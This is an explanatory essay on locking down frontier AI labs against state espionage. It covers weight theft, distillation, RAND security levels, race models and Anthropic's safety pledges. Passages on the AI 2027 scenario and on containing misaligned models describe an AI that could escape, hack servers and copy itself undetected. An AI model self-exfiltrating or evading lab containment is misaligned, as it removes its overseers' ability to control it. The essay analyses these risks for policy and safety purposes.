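# The safety case for locking down frontier AI labs against state espionage

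## What is a frontier AI lab asked to protect, and from whom?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since about 2023, some AI safety writers and security specialists have argued that these labs need the kind of protection governments give weapons programmes, because rival states will otherwise steal what the companies build. The fullest version of the proposal, here called "lock-down", includes data centres with no connection to outside networks, background investigations of staff, strict secrecy about research and close work with intelligence agencies.

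The safety case for locking down frontier AI labs is that theft would put powerful models in the hands of people nobody supervises, and that a close race with a rival leaves little time for caution. Engineers use "safety case" differently, to mean a document that sets out, with evidence, why a particular system (a reactor, a railway signal, or lately an AI model) is safe enough to run. A lab could write an excellent document of this kind about its newest model and still guard the model badly.

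### The file, the know-how and the answers

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND that gave this debate most of its vocabulary, concentrates on the weights file because producing it is so expensive. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since overtaken both. But running a copy cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would also need the architecture (the layout of the network before training), but might be able to work it out from the file. The stolen copy would not have the owner's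 monitoring or usage limits. A leaked file also can't be recalled, and by RAND's count, one of the leading models of its time had already leaked, arguably two.

Frontier model weights are easier to protect because they are large. They already ran to terabytes in 2024, so copying them creates traffic that a security team can watch for or throttle. Most employees also don't need access to the weights themselves, because an interface can let them use the model without letting them copy it.

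Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques and know-how for building better models, are not bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, calls them "algorithmic insights". The term covers network designs, ways of preparing data, methods for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks for running a finished model faster or getting better answers out of it. It excludes ideas that are already public. A single secret may exist at once as code, as an internal memo and as something a dozen researchers simply know. Some are tiny, and experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

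Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer a year behind on methods would need roughly three times the computing power to get the same result, and theft could close that gap. But the figure measures all progress in methods, including what researchers published openly, so it is weak evidence of how much any one lab's secrets are worth. Some secrets keep their value for years, while others lose it within weeks because a competitor finds the same thing independently.

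A stolen weights file gives the thief one working model, usable at once, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a model, but each model they trained later would have been easier to use. This suggests that a country with a small AI industry would gain more from the weights, while one with strong labs might well prefer the methods. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

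The remaining thing of value is a model's outputs, the answers it gives, which a rival can exploit without breaking into anything. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a smaller and cheaper "student" learning from a larger "teacher". Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over competitors who distil a lab's models without permission, through accounts that hide who they are. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and thought it likely that the Chinese government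 knew.

A distilled model is an imitation, and people disagree about how good the imitation is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that foreign firms could release products that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in the same memo he doubted that models with such "fragile foundations" would prove reliable. Anthropic worries that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, though Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses.

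Distillation is hard to prevent by locking down a lab, because a company that sells access to a model has to send its answers to strangers. An air gap (the complete separation of a computer network from outside networks) cannot protect answers that the company has already sold. The problem is smaller if the company never sells access to the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, focuses mainly on labs whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Much of such a model's value would come from work inside the company, where its outputs can stay. The standard's list of things to protect includes weights, research, outputs and inputs. It includes inputs because an enemy could plant harmful material in a model's training data.

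### What a state can do that a criminal cannot

Most attackers, including states, break into computer systems through poorly maintained software and careless people. When that fails, an intelligence service can recruit an employee, put pressure on one, or get its own candidate hired. It can tamper with equipment before delivery, send people into a building, and intercept communications with legal protection from its own government. It can also spend years on one target. Criminals use some of these methods too, such as bribery, but they rarely combine them all against a single company. In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and its experts judged that eight were probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

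States can also run many operations at once. An intelligence service that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can exploit it against many targets, with little extra effort for each one. RAND cites a few indications of scale: 231 offensive cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, according to documents described in the Washington Post, and 2023 remarks by the FBI director that implied more than 175,000 Chinese hackers. These figures are rough, and they indicate the size of state programs more than their skill.

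RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Attacker class | Rough upper size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such attempts |
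| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: routine operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

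Each level includes the measures of those below it. The scale originally applied to weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching one for algorithmic secrets, the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

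The insiders in the OC3 row are people acting on their own, such as a disgruntled researcher. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service has its money and patience behind them, so they belong further down the table.

The wording changes at the bottom from "likely" to "could plausibly claim" because the top of the scale is less certain. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, and they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but hardly agreed at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle the matter because, as many of the national security experts told RAND, the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks never come to light. Security teams meet the attackers described at the lower levels all the time,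 but the higher levels are informed guesswork, and people who cite "SL5" as if it were a precise engineering standard are claiming too much.

The difference between OC4 and OC5 is as much about priority as ability. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends largely on how badly some government wants what the lab has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of the lock-down, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world. He thought that China's leadership probably did not yet give it that priority, and that this gave the labs some time to prepare. He writes most about China, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, whereas RAND does not name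 any country in its classes.

### What the proposal contains and where it came from

The lock-down has four parts, and Aschenbrenner asks for all of them:

- State-grade security for machines and buildings: data centres behind an air gap, with guards and fortifications to match the most secure military bases.
- Vetting, which means checking the background, finances and contacts of staff before and during their access to secrets. At its strictest it requires a security clearance, a government's formal permission to see classified information.
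- Secrecy, in particular compartmentalization: dividing up secrets so that each person knows only the part that their work needs. Researchers would do that work in rooms of the type that governments build for classified material.
- Partnership with intelligence agencies, which would test the labs' defences and help with counterintelligence, the business of finding and stopping other people's spies.

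Nobody has to accept all four together. Much of what RAND puts at the lower levels is good practice in any careful company, and hardly anyone objects to it. The serious disagreement is about the upper levels and the role of the state. Some critics see securitization there, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable.

The proposal took shape over about three years. RAND issued an interim report in 2023 and a full one in 2024. The full report urged labs to start investing at once but left open which level they should reach. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner made the proposal a political demand. He argued that only government help could keep the secrets in, and that keeping them in would preserve a lead that America could use partly for safety. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project of lab security staff, data centre operators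 and government specialists, began work in March 2025. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, appeared with its own security forecast. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described the Task Force as around 40 people working "quietly". By March 2026, when it published its draft standard, its technical track alone had 100 people. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo went further than the RAND report he had led by calling for a national effort to reach the top level.

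The Task Force wants labs to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt it today. It hopes to have that option ready by 2028 or 2029, since buildings and specialized chips take years to prepare. That may be too late for the situation it has in mind. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page at the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that by default such systems will probably arrive before SL5.

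## Why would theft by a rival state make AI less safe?

Aschenbrenner worries more about spies stealing a model that can do AI research by itself than about any other theft from a lab. He explains why in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Much of the chapter is about American power, and he plainly wants the United States to win. But it also contains an argument for people who care mainly about avoiding an AI catastrophe, and they could accept most of it without caring much who wins.

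### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

1. Within a few years, a leading lab will build an automated AI researcher. Many copies working together will improve AI much faster than people can (an "intelligence explosion") and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
2. Rival states will realize this and put enormous effort into stealing the model or the methods behind it. Labs with the security of an ordinary start-up can't stop them.
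3. A state with the stolen model can start its own intelligence explosion, even if it was far behind before. The leader's advantage disappears.
4. A lead of one to two years gives the leader a reasonable margin to get safety right. A lead of one to two months gives it none, because neither side dares to pause.
5. The rival may well skip precautions that a responsible lab would take, which would push the leader into running great risks too.
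6. Strict security would slow the labs down, but it would cost them less of their lead than theft would.

Aschenbrenner gives three examples of how a lab could use an extra year. It could spend six more months on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), use its AI to defend against newly invented weapons, or give officials time to think. A lab might not use its lead in these ways.

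Aschenbrenner admits that security slows research, and he treats this as a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may fall behind its American competitors, so no lab volunteers. If every lab accepts it, he argues, the country keeps 90% of its speed, whereas it would have no advantage if spies stole everything at once. He also expects a gradual tightening now to hurt less than a sudden crackdown later.

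Another reason for the labs to act together is that a spy who can't get into the leading lab can steal from the runner-up. If the runner-up is three months behind, the leader's advantage over the thief shrinks to about three months, however good the leader's own security is.

Theft could also do harm without an AI race. A terrorist group or a reckless government could use a stolen model to make weapons. And a lab that can't stop thieves may also be unable to contain a misaligned model.

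### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells much of this as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and regularly pass on its methods. The weights are harder to steal, and the spies expect only one good chance because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, which could speed up their research by nearly 50%, and waiting for a better one that they might never be able to steal.

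In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain, a fictional US company. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its methods. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. In February OpenBrain shows the model to US officials, who add security requirements to its defence contract, but too late to stop China from stealing the weights. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

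The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do little damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily guarded, air-gapped zone. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. In this story, theft makes the world more dangerous partly because it provokes retaliation, which Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out.

The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it's still a guess. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and the theft happens in February 2027. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, China again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind. So the group still finds the theft plausible, but the second story isn't independent evidence for the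 first.

### Would a stolen model be enough?

The value of an automated AI researcher depends on computing power, which limits how many copies can run and how many experiments they can try. Aschenbrenner overlooks this when he claims that stolen weights would be all China needed to automate AI research and build superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain fills three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 just to produce training data, while DeepCent is still struggling to run its stolen copy efficiently.

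Real Chinese companies are short of computing power too. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

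A thief would probably make a big jump and then progress more slowly. The stolen model would also become outdated. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month after the theft, and a thief with far fewer chips would tend to fall behind again unless it kept stealing. Stolen methods could make up for part of the chip shortage, and Aschenbrenner thinks they are worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power. He also thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States, since it would find a 100-gigawatt cluster much easier to build. That may be true, but power plants and data centres take years to build, and the final race he describes could come down to months. A theft would still greatly shrink the US lead, though the claim that "any lead the US had would vanish" seems too strong.

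### Would the rival be less careful?

Aschenbrenner's premise that China "might not have the same caution" is tentative, and he offers no evidence about Chinese labs' safety practices.

There is now some evidence, and it's mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI testing centres on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights for anyone to download, which doesn't seem very cautious. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so we can't tell from these tests how much better those safeguards are.

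The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government services, though the military and security agencies have long had their own interest in it. If he's right, China's leaders might not rush to build superintelligence after stealing an automated researcher, but they could change their minds once they saw what it could do. It also isn't clear that the United States is holding back. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

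The safety argument holds even if the rival isn't reckless. Two fairly careful labs could still push each other into taking risks, because each fears that the other will skimp on safety first. In that case the leading lab contributes to the danger too, and an agreement to slow down together might help as much as better security.

### Does it have to happen now?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner was concerned about theft just before an intelligence explosion, when each month of lead would matter more. If AI triples the speed of research, a six-month lead equals 18 months of ordinary progress. He conceded that it didn't matter much whether someone stole GPT-4.

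He thought protecting methods was more urgent. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would discover the key breakthroughs for AGI and promptly leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026. Chinese labs have stayed close behind, but this doesn't confirm his prediction, because they could have kept up without stealing breakthroughs.

Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's dates were wrong and that believing them was dangerous. He warned that leaders who expect a struggle for survival within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs and shutting out foreign researchers. If AGI arrived ten years later, there would be ten more years for alignment research and for building trust between governments. His technical case now looks weak. He wrote that language models can't reason, but the strongest US models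 that UK AISI and CAISI tested completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The full exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. But his political warning doesn't depend on what the models can do.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* now stresses that 2027 was only its single most likely year for AGI, and in July 2025 it pushed its median forecast for an AI that can outdo the best human coders back by a year and a half. This uncertainty is still a good reason to start on measures that take years, such as secure chips and buildings. But measures that slow research set a lab back more the earlier they start. A 10% slowdown loses six months of progress over five years, so a lab that locks down fully long before anyone attempts a serious theft could lose its lead through the slowdown alone.

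### Dangers that don't need a race

Aschenbrenner expects stolen superintelligence to spread new weapons of mass destruction to "dozens of rogue states". A shortage of chips matters less for this risk, because a government that wants help with one weapon doesn't need thousands of copies of a model. It also doesn't need to catch up with the leader to do harm, much as a small nuclear arsenal would be dangerous in reckless hands.

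But strong models also spread without theft, because several Chinese labs publish their weights for anyone to download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

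Locking down the leading labs would therefore keep a dangerous ability from reckless actors for some months, or longer if open-weight developers stop publishing or fall further behind. Those months could still be valuable, because defenders would have some time to find and repair software flaws before everyone has a tool for exploiting them. On a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, the most capable models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

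The argument about misaligned models concerns escape by the model itself rather than theft. Aschenbrenner wants labs to build and test dangerous systems behind an air gap first. Some defences help against both. A limit on how much data can leave a building makes it harder for a spy to copy the weights and for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

Unlike an outside attacker, a model already runs on the lab's own computers, and the lab may have given it passwords and work to do. Background checks on staff and keeping research secret from China won't stop it. So the need to guard against the model itself supports only part of the lock-down, mainly the technical controls. But this argument holds even if no foreign state ever tries to steal anything, and someone who dislikes all talk of an AI race can accept it.

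### When is security worth the delay?

Aschenbrenner compares 90% of a country's speed with 0% of its lead. A country that works at 90% of its former speed for two years loses 2.4 months of progress. If it would otherwise have been 12 months ahead, it still has 9.6 months, or 80% of its lead. If it would have been 4 months ahead, it has 1.6 months, or 40%. He also assumes that spies get everything without strict security and nothing with it.

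A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let *L* be the lead in months if there is no theft and no slowdown, and *r* the lead that remains after a theft. The chance of theft is *p0* without strict security and *p1* with it. Security slows research by a fraction *s* for *T* months. The expected lead, meaning the average over the cases with and without theft, is then:

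- without strict security: (1 − *p0*)*L* + *p0* *r*
- with strict security: (1 − *p1*)(*L* − *sT*) + *p1* *r*

Suppose that theft would cut a 12-month lead to one month, and that tighter security would lower the chance of theft from 60% to 20% but slow research by 10% for 24 months, which takes 2.4 months off the lead. The expected lead is then 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4 months without the tighter security and 0.8 × 9.6 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 7.9 months with it.

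| Lead without theft or slowdown | Expected lead without strict security | Expected lead with strict security |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 7 months | 3.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 8 months | 3.8 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 5.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 18 months | 7.8 months | 12.7 months |

With these numbers, security is worth the delay if the lead is longer than 5.8 months. A country with a short lead has little to lose to a spy, and the delay would use up most of that lead.

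The break-even lead depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to 3.4 months if security slows research by only 5%, and rises to 8.2 months if security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to just 40%. If the thief's shortage of chips leaves the leader three months ahead after a theft, the break-even lead is 7.8 months, so doubts about what a thief could do with stolen weights matter.

The average lead also doesn't show how likely a lab is to have enough time. If a lab needs six months to make its systems safe, and anything less is useless, then strict security raises its chance of having enough time from 40% to 80% when it starts with a 12-month lead. When it starts with a 7-month lead, strict security lowers the chance from 40% to zero, because the slowdown alone cuts the lead to 4.6 months. The calculation leaves out retaliation, the spread of weapons and the containment of misaligned models,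 all of which count in favour of security even when the lead is short.

### How big is the lead now?

The measured gap between American and Chinese AI is much smaller than the lead of several years that Aschenbrenner expected American labs to have if they kept their secrets. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

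Other estimates of the lag are lower. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. The headline is overstated, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the American models at hacking.

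Stanford University's AI Index says the gap between US and Chinese AI has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%. These figures are hard to use here because a 3% difference in test scores could take a few weeks or a year to close.

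The gap may now be growing again. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, November 2026) described delays at the Chinese labs Z.AI and DeepSeek. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

A reasonable estimate of the lead is four to nine months, a range that includes the 5.8-month break-even point. At four months the illustrative lock-down loses more lead than it saves, and at seven it gains half a month, which is too little to rely on given how rough the inputs are. So the race argument doesn't currently support heavy measures that slow everyone down by 10%. It does support lighter ones, because at a 5% slowdown security is worth the delay even with a four-month lead.

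Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the labs leak, and would grow if they stopped. That may be partly true, but Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' ability to stay close to their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, and guards and air gaps do little about any of these. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that each round of distillation gives Chinese developers a permanent gain just as AI begins to speed up AI research. If so, cutting off distillation and closing the loopholes in chip export controls might lengthen the lead more than fortifying the labs would.

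All these estimates compare released models. A spy would want unreleased ones, like Agent-2 in the story, and outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are.

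## Would a protected lead be spent on safety?

A lead over rivals lets a lab slow down but doesn't force it to. If the leader keeps working at full speed, stopping spies may still keep dangerous models from reckless governments, but it adds no time for alignment research.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes how a careful leader might use its lead. His "Plan C" is a fallback if the world fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company that doesn't. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI just short of superintelligence, and release the result just before the others overtake them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race goes on.

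Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance. Either way, people who see themselves as the good side speed up now so that they have room to do good things later. The two plans differ only when the leader is supposed to stop. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what use it is to reach AGI a year or two early and then stand by while rivals catch up. Alexander would answer that the leader must have solved alignment by then, and nobody knows whether a few months would be enough.

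### A race in which caution is slow

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

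The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

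Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to compete as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

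The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the second team from winning, so *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster. If a theft cut the lead to 0.1, the risk would rise to 90%. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, and it requires only that the leader fears disaster and can see that its lead gives it room to be careful.

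The surprising result concerns what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

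A high *μ* means differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. It is always safest for teams to know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, but a lab can hardly avoid knowing roughly how capable it is, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If they also know each other's capability, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams.

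So hiding capabilities helps when rivals are very hostile or skill matters a lot. In the fourth row, where rivals are less hostile and have more to gain from skimping on safety, openness is safer. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for an agreement.

The result is about knowing how capable a rival is. A company can publish its test scores while keeping its weights and methods secret, so none of this settles whether a lab should guard its weights. Theft matters in the model because it narrows the gap and can bring another serious competitor into the race. With *μ* and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

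### When it helps to know the score

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, each with a net performance *k* (capability minus safety), and the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*m* *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* *k*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. At low decisiveness, skimping on safety barely improves a state's chances, so neither state does much of it. As decisiveness rises, the race generally becomes more dangerous.

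Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In simulations with fairly high enmity, open capabilities were safer than private ones when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness near the end of a race, when people know what works and expect rapid progress. If they are right, the case for hiding capabilities is strongest in the period that worries Aschenbrenner, just before an intelligence explosion, and weaker earlier.

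The historical examples that Emery-Xu and his co-authors give don't prove much. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and his co-authors blame secrecy for the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, which doesn't fit their explanation well. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race.

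This model treats espionage only as a source of knowledge about a rival's capability. A report that the other side is far ahead could make an early race safer, but the same report in a close final sprint could make it more dangerous. Stealing the weights is different because it changes the thief's own capability, which the model holds fixed. Emery-Xu and his co-authors mention an estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, but they leave theft to future research, so their findings on openness are not evidence that it is harmless.

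In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that trails a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Stealing the leader's system is one way to catch up, so good security could keep the trailing state cautious as well as the leader.

### Which rival is the leader worried about?

Both models assume that the competitors take the risk of disaster seriously. Real executives may think that a disaster is unlikely, or that other people would suffer most of the harm, and so spend less of their lead on safety than the formula predicts. The basic models also assume that the race has a single finish line and that only the winner can cause harm. In reality, labs sell one AI system after another and use the income to train the next, and several labs can cause harm. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors made the loser's precautions affect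 the risk too, both sides took less care, because each shared the benefit of its caution with the other.

A more basic problem is that Δ measures the distance to the nearest competitor, wherever it is. Suppose the best American lab is one month ahead of another American lab and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. A perfect defence against Chinese spies would protect the seven-month lead, but the leader still couldn't pause for more than one month without losing first place. The more the leader cares about customers and investors, the more that one month matters.

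*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently winning. Anthropic's public share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He described them as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026).

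### What Anthropic did with its promises

Anthropic is the best test of whether a lab would use a protected lead for safety, because it has talked more about safety than its competitors. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied even if other labs carried on.

In November the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organizers cited the February decision. The newsletter counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and works on the risk of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. People who disagree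 that much about AI probably signed for different reasons, so the signatures are weaker evidence than the February decision.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues against a pause (Amodei, 2026). He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices gets its competitors to copy them. He writes that this works better when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their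 job.

The race to the top is real, and Amodei gives an example. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But copying a practice is different from giving up first place. Anthropic refuses to stop alone because, as in Armstrong's model, a team that slows down by itself loses to the next team. Its decision shows that a lab with close competitors won't bind itself to stop, but not what Anthropic would do with a long lead over everyone. Locking down the labs would leave those competitors just as close.

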